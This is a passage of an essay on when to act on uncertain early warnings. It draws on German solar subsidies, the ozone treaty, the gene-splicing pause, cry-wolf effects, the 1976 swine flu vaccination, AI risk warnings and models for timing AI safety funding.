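Federal support for new vaccines, by contrast, has fallen. In May 2025 HHS cancelled more than $700 million in awards to Moderna for pandemic flu vaccines, including one against H5N1, the virus that had worried California officials in 2006. In August it began closing 22 other mRNA vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million. These vaccines carry genetic instructions that developers can quickly rewrite for a new virus. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said they protect poorly against respiratory infections, a claim many vaccine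 researchers disputed. If the cancellations delay the next pandemic vaccine, hospitals will need more masks in the meantime.

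## Early action that paid off: solar subsidies, the ozone treaty and gene-splicing rules

An expired mask leaves its buyer with nothing, but Germany's solar purchases in the 2000s helped to bring down the price of panels for buyers all over the world. Similar panels cost far less a decade later, which made the early purchases look like a poor deal.

### German solar power

Germany's Renewable Energy Sources Act came into force on 1 April 2000. It offered owners of renewable power systems a feed-in tariff, a fixed price for each kilowatt-hour they supplied to the grid. The first solar tariff was 99 pfennig (about 51 euro cents), according to the power-trading company Next Kraftwerke. Owners kept their original price for 20 years, but the government could offer less to people who installed panels later, and did so many times. *Repowering Germany's renewable energy act* (pv magazine, 2025) counts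 seven amendments to the law.

The price of solar modules had been falling for decades by 2000, but nobody could be sure the decline would continue. Some experts were far too pessimistic. *Charge Carrier Dynamics of Methylammonium Lead-Iodide Perovskite Solar Cells* (2016) reports that the Swiss electricity company Axpo once estimated the 2030 cost of solar power. Within five years, the Swiss feed-in tariff was well below that estimate.

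The case for buying early rested on the *learning curve*, the tendency of a product's cost to fall as manufacturers make more of it:

C = C₀ × (Q / Q₀)^(−b)

Q is the total amount that manufacturers have made, and C is the cost of the next unit. C₀ is the cost of a unit when the total was Q₀, and b measures how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) reports that solar modules have become about 20% cheaper with each doubling since the 1970s, which makes b about 0.32.

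Suppose solar panels cost $4 per watt once manufacturers have made one gigawatt of them, and the cost falls by 20% each time total production doubles. Panels will then cost $3.20 per watt at two gigawatts and $2.56 at four. If solar power can compete without help at $1 per watt, manufacturers must make about 74 gigawatts first. Until then, somebody has to pay the difference between the cost and $1, a total of about $30 billion.

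That bill depends heavily on the learning rate. If each doubling cut the cost by only 10%, the total would be about $1.6 trillion. *Evaluating RES support* (Newbery, 2017) gives rates of 20–22% for solar panels, 12% for onshore wind, and 1–5% for capturing and storing carbon dioxide. Nuclear power shows no such fall in cost, according to *Electricity in international comparison* (2025). A government that had subsidized a technology with a lower learning rate might have paid for decades without reaching a competitive price.

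### How much the early purchases lowered the price

A learning curve shows that cost and production moved together, but it doesn't prove that production lowered the cost. If laboratories would have made the same discoveries anyway, Germany could have waited and bought cheap panels later.

Kavlak and colleagues tried to explain why the cost of solar modules fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012. They wrote an equation for the cost of a module that included its efficiency, the silicon it used and the size of the factory, then calculated how much each factor contributed to the fall. They credit about 60% of the fall to policies that created a market for solar power, such as feed-in tariffs, assuming that half of the gains from research came from private companies responding to that market. If private research achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the policies' share would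 still be about a third.

The evidence on factories is the most persuasive. A typical factory could make 13 megawatts of modules a year in 2001 and 1,000 megawatts in 2012, and this growth explains almost 40% of the fall in cost over those years. Companies had little reason to build such large factories until they had enough customers. But the 60% covers the policies of every country since 1980, and the cost had already fallen to $4.08 by 2001, when the German law was a year old.

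*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) similarly finds that solar electricity became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1957 and 2005, and another ten times cheaper since. It attributes only about 0.05% of the total decline to China, which came to dominate manufacturing in the later period. That figure is misleading because it measures the decline in dollars, and the 1957 price was so high that later savings look tiny beside it. The last tenfold fall made solar power cheap enough to compete with coal and gas.

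*Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2022) uses a model of competition between panel makers to estimate that buyers would have installed 78% less solar power from 2010 to 2015 if no country had subsidised it. Even with the same panel technology, weaker demand would have cut installations by 51%. The rest of the drop comes from companies having less reason to improve their panels. Gerarden measured improvement by how much sunlight a panel turns into electricity, and gains in this measure explain between 3% and 32% of the fall in production costs over those years. The subsidies' exact effect on the price remains uncertain.

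### Who paid and who gained

German electricity customers paid for the tariffs through a levy on their bills. In 2014 the levy was 6.24 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 22% of the household price, according to *Revisiting the Merit-Order Effect of Renewable Energy Sources* (2013). A household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year would have paid about €218. The levy supported wind and other renewables as well as solar.

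Frondel, Schmidt and Vance (2013), in *Solarweltmeister Deutschland?*, put the German subsidies for panels installed from 2000 to 2010 at about €82 billion, almost three times an earlier forecast. By the end of 2012 the figure was nearly €110 billion. The cost rose quickly because a worldwide glut made panels cheap while the tariff stayed high, so people rushed to install them. They also argue that the programme did almost nothing for the environment and that the jobs it created did not last, as several solar companies went bankrupt. These totals depend on assumptions about future electricity prices, and the Wuppertal Institute disputed an earlier estimate of €66 billion from Frondel's institute.

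Part of the expense came from the subsidy's design. Von Ditfurth and Rausch (2025), in *How Cost-Effective Were Subsidies for Solar Energy in Germany?*, found that homeowners valued each euro of future income from their panels at 67 cents. Between 2012 and 2021, upfront grants would have produced as many home installations for 36% less, saving about €2.7 billion.

Germans are still paying subsidies for renewable plants built in earlier years. According to pv magazine, researchers at the Brandenburg University of Technology estimated that €26.7 billion to €71.8 billion of net subsidy remained for existing plants, or 7–17% of the total. That implies a total of roughly €400 billion for all renewables. EWI's *Medium-term forecast*, which also includes plants that companies have yet to build, expected yearly payments to rise from more than €18 billion in 2025 to almost €23 billion by 2029. Taxpayers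 have covered the cost since the levy ended in 2022, and old rooftop systems receive much of the money, according to S&P Global (2025).

Most of the gains went abroad. Gerarden estimates that 86% of the extra solar capacity from German-induced innovation was installed outside Germany. Chinese companies made about two-thirds of the world's panels between 2010 and 2015. In 2025 solar power was Germany's second-largest source of electricity, but the country had little large-scale panel manufacturing left, according to IEA PVPS, an international research programme on solar power.

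Two commentators in Project Syndicate drew opposite conclusions from this at the time. One called the policy an economic failure, and the other predicted that the world would thank Germans for paying for the expensive phase. They were partly answering different questions, because Germany, like the first café owner, may have acted too early for its own benefit but at a good time for everyone else. In *How to judge whether supporting solar PV is justified*, Newbery finds that faster investment in solar power appeared worthwhile for the world as a whole, especially in sunny places. Germany is not especially sunny, so more of what its customers paid went towards learning how to make solar power cheaper than towards the electricity itself.

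### The ozone treaty

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments responded slowly. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed countries to research and monitoring but did not limit CFCs, as IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* explains. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The convention had already authorized the United Nations Environment Programme to start negotiating limits, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, so diplomats could begin quickly.

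Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole. That year DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, told the US Congress that the science was not conclusive, according to Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. The treaty's first targets were moderate. Richer countries would freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and halve it by the end of the 1990s. It also required a review of the science, technology and economics in 1990 and at least every four years after that.

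Research soon confirmed that CFCs were to blame, and in March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making them. At the 1990 meeting in London, countries replaced the halving with a ban by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the schedule forward again, according to the encyclopedia entry *Montreal Protocol*. They could do this quickly because a tighter limit on a chemical already in the treaty binds every member automatically, as the EPA, the US environmental regulator, points out. But adding a new chemical requires each country to ratify an amendment.

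Replacing ozone-depleting chemicals cost companies money for new equipment and substitutes, and richer countries have paid billions of dollars into a fund that helps poorer ones comply with the Montreal Protocol. Some substitutes caused other problems. Hydrofluorocarbons, for example, don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate, so countries amended the treaty in 2016 to reduce them too. The EPA expects the ozone layer to heal fully around the middle of this century.

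Waiting for proof would have caused lasting harm because the main CFCs stay in the atmosphere for roughly 50 to 100 years. In Pindyck's example, a similarly slow-decaying pollutant made it better to act before learning how bad the damage was. The treaty came before the proof, but the hole already existed, so negotiators did not have to predict when the harm would begin. They also had an easier technical problem than California's regulators did in 1990, since manufacturers already had substitutes for some uses, such as spray cans, and were developing others.

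### The pause on gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and insert it into another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Nobody knew whether this was a realistic danger, but Berg postponed the experiment.

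In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, including those that added tumour-virus genes or new antibiotic resistance to bacteria. Almost all researchers appear to have complied. The following February, about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment, and to keep avoiding the most dangerous kinds. For most researchers, the pause had lasted about seven months.

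The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory security, from an ordinary bench to a sealed room with airlocks, and required weakened bacteria for some experiments. They also banned a few kinds of experiment. Scientists with NIH funding had to follow the guidelines, and companies did so voluntarily.

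The feared dangers did not appear in tests. Researchers at NIH put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria rarely or never infected the mice, and were far less infectious than the virus itself. Other work showed that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. NIH began loosening the guidelines in 1979, and within a few years most gene-splicing experiments needed only basic precautions.

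James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but soon regretted it. He and other critics argued that the scientists had raised an alarm without evidence and then wasted years of work on needless precautions. The race to make human insulin supports their complaint. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert took its experiment to a high-security British laboratory at Porton Down because the rules for human DNA were so strict. The trip failed when the team found that it had copied a rat gene by mistake. The company Genentech built its insulin gene from chemicals, which freed it from the strictest rules, and made human insulin that year.

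Defenders of the guidelines reply that the guidelines prevented stricter laws. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments for several months from 1976, and Congress considered bills on gene splicing but passed none. Watson's side can answer that the scientists' own warning caused much of the public concern behind these measures. Neither side can show what would have happened without the letter.

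The short pause is easier to defend than the years of strict rules. In 1974 the possible harm was an epidemic, and the scientists expected to understand the risk much better within months. The guidelines probably prevented very little harm, and their burden on researchers grew with every year that NIH took to relax them. The biotechnology industry still grew, and US regulators approved Genentech's insulin in 1982.

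### Pioneers and followers in business

Companies that enter a market first often do badly even when the product succeeds. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) searched old books and magazines for the first company to sell each of 36 kinds of product, from chewing gum to video recorders. Of the 36 pioneers, 17 (47%) had failed, meaning they no longer sold the product under the original brand. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, and only four still led their markets.

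Earlier studies had put pioneers' average market share at about 30%. Their databases left out failed companies, and in one database 52% of businesses described themselves as pioneers. When Golder and Tellis counted only surviving pioneers, the average share rose from 10% to 19%.

Companies that led a market during its early growth did much better than pioneers, and only 8% of them failed. They had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years for products introduced since the Second World War. In disposable nappies, for instance, Chux came first in 1950, but Pampers arrived in 1961 and became a leading brand.

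Golder and Tellis chose the second group because those companies had already become leaders, so the 8% failure rate leaves out every follower that entered late and never succeeded. The figures therefore don't show that waiting cuts the risk of failure from 47% to 8%.

Two of the three samples were chosen in ways that favoured pioneers. One came from a list of brands that had led their markets for decades, and the other consisted of products with famous pioneers. The failure rate among the famous pioneers was only 29%, compared with 53% in the sample chosen without regard to success. The study also measured market share and survival but not profit. A pioneer could have been profitable for years before it closed, or failed for reasons unrelated to timing.

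All 36 products eventually found a market, so these companies were right about demand, yet nearly half of them failed. Golder and Tellis cite a 1988 review by Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery that gives four reasons a pioneer may lose its lead: rivals can copy its work cheaply, technology can change, customers can come to want something else, and the pioneer may be slow to respond. Changing technology may explain why 67% of pioneers failed in durable goods such as fax machines, but only 28% in goods such as soft drinks. A later entrant can avoid much of the development cost by waiting through what *Pioneer advantage* (Cahill, 1996) calls a product's "long useless stage".

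### Why these early steps did better

Cheap copying of a new technology hurts the company that pioneered it, but can be the main benefit of a public programme. Chinese manufacturers that learned from the German market made solar panels cheaper for everyone. By contrast, GM's knowledge of large nickel-metal hydride batteries went to an oil company and helped few people. A government therefore has a better reason than a company to pay for learning about a technology early, provided that others can use the results.

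All three successes also had a way to correct mistakes, as did California's electric-car rule, which regulators changed repeatedly. The successes differed from California's rule in who lost when the rules changed. When California cancelled its quotas, the companies that had invested most in batteries lost the market the state had promised them. Germany cut its tariffs only for new panels and kept its promises to existing owners. The ozone treaty became stricter, which benefited companies that had already developed substitutes. NIH loosened its rules, but few people had invested in anything that depended on strict rules.

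The decisions varied much more in how hard they were to reverse. Biologists could end their pause at a single meeting, having lost mainly a few months of research. Germany had promised each solar panel owner 20 years of payments and could not withdraw them if panel prices stopped falling. Its policy looks wise partly because solar power kept its unusually high learning rate. If the rate had been 10%, as in the earlier example, Germany might now be a standard case of acting too early.

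Germany's early support for solar power lasted because its funding did not run out. The telecom companies had to repay lenders on fixed dates, and California's stockpile needed new money in every state budget. The German levy rose automatically to cover the tariffs, so solar owners did not depend on a yearly vote. The automatic increases also let the cost reach almost three times the forecast before the government made deep cuts to the tariff.

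## Lost credibility: whether early warnings weaken later ones

James Watson complained that the gene-splicing researchers had raised an alarm without evidence. People who do that may lose credibility as well as the years they spend on needless precautions, and the public or the government may then ignore a later warning that is correct. Psychologists call this the *false alarm effect*, or the cry-wolf effect.

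### Electric shocks and icy roads

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect in the laboratory by threatening volunteers with electric shocks. The volunteers received three successive warnings before each shock and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. When Breznitz cancelled a shock and later threatened another, people were less afraid the second time. He suspected that the moment of decision linked fear to action, so in a later experiment he controlled how long volunteers had to decide.

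Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, at the University of Washington, had volunteers decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer that was sometimes wrong. False alarms made the volunteers less likely to follow the advice, though the effect was modest. PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk, calls this the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings. Volunteers trusted and followed the advice more when it included a probability, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

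In both experiments, the volunteers had little information besides the warnings. Outside the laboratory, people can also look at the sky, watch television or ask a neighbour.

### Tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service calculates a false alarm ratio, the share of its tornado warnings for which no tornado occurs in the warned area and period. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) put the national ratio at 74% over the previous five years. The ratio varies by area, so researchers can check whether people in areas with higher ratios fare worse when a tornado strikes.

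The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado), allowing for other differences between the storms and places. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas. But they had no data on whether people ignored warnings.

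Within a month of a severe storm, Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done when the warning came. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to take any protective action. The researchers estimated that if 60% of people would act in one county, about 55% would act in a similar county where the ratio was ten percentage points higher. The difference was larger for taking shelter.

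It isn't clear how false alarms could have caused this, because people barely noticed them. When asked to rate how often false alarms happened in their area, from 1 for never to 10 for very frequently, 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. People's estimates also didn't predict how they responded. Counties with many false alarms may differ from others in some unmeasured way, and Trainor and colleagues advise caution about their result.

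*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports a later survey of the southeastern United States that did not find the same pattern. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people protected themselves, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

### Two hurricanes in one summer

In 1996, South Carolina's governor ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed 271 residents of two South Carolina towns less than two weeks after the second storm. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reports that 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, and that 76% had made the same choice both times. Most of those who planned to stay next time thought their homes were safe, and only a few blamed earlier false alarms.

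But Fran was the stronger storm, so more people would probably have left for it anyway. Without the false alarm over Bertha, the figure might have been higher than 60%. Dow also thought that the officials had lost a great deal of credibility. More than twice as many residents named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source as named the governor's office. But *Warning Fatigue*, a doctoral thesis on Australian bushfires (Mackie, 2013), points out that nobody had measured the officials' credibility before the first storm, so it may already have been low.

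The hurricane and tornado results may differ because hurricanes give people more time to decide. A hurricane takes days to arrive, so residents can follow its path and judge the danger for themselves. A tornado warning may leave only minutes, so people have to rely mostly on the warning. South Carolina's residents could also see that Bertha was a real storm that had hit elsewhere. Agencies can reduce scepticism by being open with the public, according to UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), but warnings about hazards with many false alarms still become less effective over time at getting people to act early.

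### Warnings that go on for years

Mackie argues that researchers were too quick to dismiss warning fatigue as a myth, because they had mostly studied disasters that arrive quickly. Australian fire agencies warn about bushfires every year, but a major disaster comes only every ten or twenty years. Mackie surveyed people in fire-prone areas during the 2011–12 season and found that fatigue made them pay less attention to warnings. Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth* adds that fatigue was highest at the start of the season and then fell. The news had covered the coming fires all winter, so people were already tired of the subject when the official warnings began.

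Another long warning came from Iben Browning, a business consultant who predicted a large earthquake around New Madrid, Missouri, for about 3 December 1990. Almost all seismologists rejected the prediction, but it received enormous publicity. The earthquake did not happen, and a study that Mackie describes found that afterward people thought less about earthquakes, prepared less and considered the threat smaller.

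That response was partly reasonable. Anyone who had worried only because of Browning had good grounds to stop. But New Madrid had very large earthquakes in 1811 and 1812 and could have more, and Browning's mistake was no evidence about that danger. The risk consultant Peter Sandman told Mackie that overstating how likely or how close a disaster is damages credibility far more than overstating how bad it could be. If Sandman is right, predicting too early a date is especially likely to damage a forecaster's credibility.

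### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

The sociologist Allan Mazur examined 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s about technologies such as birth control pills and water fluoridation. He argues that when officials act quickly on a warning that proves false, they waste money, frighten people and lose credibility.

In early 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. It resembled the virus that scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, who ran the CDC, recommended vaccinating almost the whole country, and President Gerald Ford announced the plan on 24 March. The health secretary, David Mathews, had told budget officials in a memo that projections showed the virus killing a million Americans that year, but he gave no probability. Many of the scientists involved thought a pandemic was possible but not likely.

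Vaccination began in October, although nobody had found the virus spreading between people outside Fort Dix. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the program because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 in all.

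The pandemic never came, so the forecast was wrong rather than early. The 2009 swine flu pandemic came 33 years after the date Mathews gave and was caused by a different virus. People who trust a forecaster less after a wrong forecast may be judging the forecaster more accurately, but if the forecast was only early, they become less careful while the danger is still coming.

Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the next health secretary, criticised officials for treating the decisions to make the vaccine and to use it as one. The government could have ordered the vaccine in March, stored it, and started injections only if the virus appeared somewhere else. Officials reasonably objected that flu might cross the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people. But storing the vaccine would have preserved most of the protection, and without a second outbreak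 nobody would have fallen ill from the vaccine.

Sencer lost his job in 1977, but lasting damage to public trust is harder to find. About 20% of Americans took the swine flu vaccine in 1976, and about 27% took the 2009 pandemic vaccine. The share of Americans over 65 who got a yearly flu shot rose from about a third in 1989 to about two-thirds a decade later. We can't tell from these figures how many people would have accepted vaccines without the 1976 programme, but there is no sign in them that it made the public ignore later advice.

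### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an AI model that could continue a short prompt with several plausible paragraphs. The company published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. It did not say when it expected serious harm. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

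In its GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI warned about spam and propaganda, not a catastrophe. Journalists shortened this to "too dangerous to release", and critics of AI safety still cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. People later misused language models in both of the ways OpenAI had described. Since 2024 OpenAI has regularly reported closing accounts that used its models for scams and covert propaganda, though much of the propaganda reached few real readers. By late 2026 anyone could download models far more capable than GPT-2.

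The warning was therefore right about the kinds of misuse but several years early about their scale. The delay did little harm, since outside researchers waited nine months for the full model and OpenAI could end the restriction whenever it chose. The damage to credibility may have been greater, because people remembered the headlines longer than the explanation.

### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter in March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a pause if the laboratories refused. Thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

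No major laboratory announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company that year. By late 2026 several companies were selling models far more powerful than GPT-4, and none had caused a catastrophe. Critics conclude that the letter's threshold for a pause was much too low.

The letter set a date for the pause but none for a disaster. It warned that AI was becoming able to compete with people at general tasks, and this has held up well, since AI agents can now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. It also asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation, but a question can't be proved wrong by a given date. Defenders add that a request for precautions is not a prediction that disaster will follow without them. That is a fair reply, but if no outcome would count against a warning, listeners can't check whether the person giving it deserves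 their trust.

The 2023 letter proposed a six-month pause, about as long as the 1974 pause on gene splicing. But the biologists who called for the 1974 pause ran the experiments themselves and expected to learn soon how dangerous the experiments were. The 2023 letter proposed that laboratories spend the pause writing shared safety rules, but gave no method for testing whether the rules worked. Competing companies also had much more money at stake in 2023 than in 1974.

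### AI and biological weapons

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave one of the few early warnings with a date. In July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that AI could not yet supply all the knowledge needed for a biological weapon. He said there was a substantial risk that within two to three years, or by mid-2025 to mid-2026, it would fill the gaps and let many more people carry out large attacks.

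The first evidence made such warnings look exaggerated. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND reported that teams planning a mock biological attack did no better with an AI model than with the internet alone. The same month, OpenAI reported a test of 100 biologists and students in which GPT-4 gave only a slight advantage, too small to rule out chance.

Later models did much better on written tests. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 correctly answered about 44% of a set of difficult questions on laboratory virology, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. That May, Anthropic added stricter protections to a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a person with basic technical training to make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar step in July.

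Laboratory work is harder to learn from a screen. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual steps, but the differences could have been due to chance.

Nobody has publicly reported a large biological attack that depended on AI, but Amodei had forecast a substantial risk that AI would gain the ability to enable one, not that an attack would happen. By the companies' own tests, he was roughly right about when the danger would become hard to rule out. By the laboratory evidence, he was probably too early about when AI would turn novices into capable attackers. The novices in the trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may already have narrowed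 that gap.

### Did advocates ask for too much too soon?

At the end of 2024, Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that AI safety advocates had damaged their own cause. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had made politicians willing to listen, and advocates used the opportunity to seek binding rules for dangers that mostly did not yet exist. Leicht (2024) gives biological weapons as his example. Advocates usually stated their uncertainty, but people remembered the frightening scenarios from short meetings and news reports. When the first studies found little current danger, the advocates lost credibility.

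Rules against future harms also burden companies with paperwork before they visibly improve anyone's life, so opponents are easy to recruit. Leicht thinks that in the fights over early legislation, such as a failed California bill, those opponents learned to work together and found out which arguments succeed, so they would be ready for the next attempt. Advocates also made allies who tied AI safety to one side of politics.

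Leicht thinks the campaigners should have concentrated on government bodies that study AI, such as the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up from late 2023. These drew much less opposition and could build expertise and trust to use later. But Britain announced its institute around the time of an international summit on AI dangers, only months after the pause letter and a shorter public statement about the risk of extinction, so a quieter campaign might not have produced the institutes at all.

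Leicht's case for waiting also depends on the danger growing gradually. He concedes that his case is less persuasive if AI could become catastrophically dangerous without first causing smaller disasters that change people's minds. He writes that if early 2023 was the only chance to act, advocates should have pushed harder.

Leicht has since become more doubtful about waiting for such a disaster. *Against Wake-Up Calls* argues that near-misses rarely make headlines, and that investigators may take years to establish that AI played a part in a cyberattack or an epidemic. The first scandal might concern something minor, such as a fake video, and lead politicians to write rules for the wrong problem. People who want to influence AI's effects, he writes, "might not get a better policy window than today". In *Powerless Predictions*, however, he stands by his complaint about 2023 that advocates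 exaggerated near-term harms and lost credibility.

### Public concern in 2026

Public concern about AI rose and then stayed high as new models were released without a disaster, though it should have fallen if early warnings had worn people out. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, 52% in August 2023 and 50% in 2025. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties said too fast, so the public has not split in the way Leicht feared. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data.

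The warnings can't account for all of the 2023 jump in concern, because millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time while also reading about the pause letter. Concern about jobs, children and fake images would have grown even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The polls are evidence against widespread fatigue, but they don't measure whether officials still trust the particular people who warned them in 2023, and Leicht's main point was about that trust.

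Some politicians now go further than the 2023 letter did. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligent AI, though Congress has not passed it. Two months later an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI's abilities could threaten human survival.

Leicht was right that the opposition would organise. In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a group with more than $100 million to spend on American elections in support of candidates who favour light rules for AI. Its backers had large investments to protect and might have formed such a group whenever strict rules first looked likely. A later campaign for rules would have delayed that opposition, but by then the companies would have had more money to spend on opposing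 them.

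## When to spend on AI safety research

AI safety research provokes less opposition than rules do, so donors and governments can pay for it years before most people worry about AI. But research can go out of date before anyone needs it. A funder can instead save the money, earn interest and spend it once the danger is clearer, though researchers may then run out of time.

### Ord's reasons for waiting and for starting early

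In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) argued that the best time to work on reducing existential risks depends on the kind of work. Existential risks are threats that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. One reason to wait is that people see distant threats less clearly than near ones, which Ord calls nearsightedness. He imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. By the end it may be clear that another risk was more important, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

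Four other effects favour starting early. One is course setting, which means deciding which way a whole effort should go. If a movement is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, it will waste fewer careers by finding out in its second year than in its tenth. Another is self-improvement, which is most useful at the start, just as a degree is more useful at 22 than at 60.

Growth means using today's work to get more done later, for example by raising money or recruiting. Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. That takes a long time, because a movement that grows by 20% a year needs about 25 years to become a hundred times as large.

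The last effect is serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. Builders can't start the tenth floor before the ninth, however many there are. A long series of discoveries may be just as hard to speed up. Ord was least sure of this effect because the business examples he knew covered a couple of years at most.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while recruiting or course setting could be worth ten times as much. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and leading AI researchers said 2050. With 25 to 35 years to go, he suggested that people recruit first, then build up money and influence, and leave most specialist research for later. He allowed for some early research to find out whether a risk was real and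 to attract academics.

Ord was right about nearsightedness. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so nobody could have studied such models in 2014. But his schedule now looks too slow. Someone who followed it might have planned to move from recruiting to research in the 2030s, by which time some forecasters now expect AI to have overtaken human researchers.

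One reader pointed out another weakness in a comment on a copy of the essay from the Global Priorities Project, writing that a movement needs real research to attract researchers, because people who only talk about research attract others who like talking about it.

The growth argument can also be taken much too far. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a simple model of spending and also applies it to labour. Suppose a movement has 1% of the workforce it needs and can grow by 20% a year. Suppose also that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost any mental work as well as a person) has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The best plan in the model is then to do nothing but recruit until 2050. If AGI arrived in 2030, a movement that followed this plan would have done no safety research.

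### The Cook and Corlouer model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, asked how fast a single funder should spend if it controlled all the money meant for AI safety. Each year the funder can pay for research, pay for influence over how companies develop AI, or save. Its only aim is to raise the chance that AGI goes well. With Cook's best guesses filled in, the main equations are:

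M′ = rM − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c · x_I^0.2 · I^0.3 − 0.25I

M is the funder's money, R is its stock of research and I is its stock of influence. Each line gives the change per year. The funder chooses x_R and x_I, the amounts it spends on research and influence. Its money grows at a rate r, which starts at 20% because the donors' wealth had been growing unusually fast, and falls towards 8.5%.

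The small exponents mean that research spending has diminishing returns. Doubling the budget in one year yields only 1.23 times as much new research, since 2^0.3 is 1.23. Leaving aside interest and depreciation, spending $10 million a year for ten years therefore buys about five times as much research as saving the money and spending all $100 million in the final year.

The stock of research also loses about 3% of its value a year, and the stock of influence loses half its value in under three years because other companies may overtake the one that listens to the funder. Influence also becomes more expensive as more people compete for it, which c represents. In the model, a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and will eventually buy 2% as much.

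Research and influence together make up the funder's preparedness. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparedness helps little when the funder has almost none, a great deal in the middle, and little when success is nearly certain. The model averages that chance over the years in which AGI might arrive. Users can add a late warning, or "fire alarm", after which the funder knows that AGI is about six months away and can quickly spend a tenth of its remaining money.

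The table gives the best average percentage of the funder's money to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. Cook and Corlouer give more than one figure for two of the cases.

| AGI as likely as not by | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| 2040 | 18 | 12 | 6–8 |
| 2050 | 15 | 10 | 5–9 |

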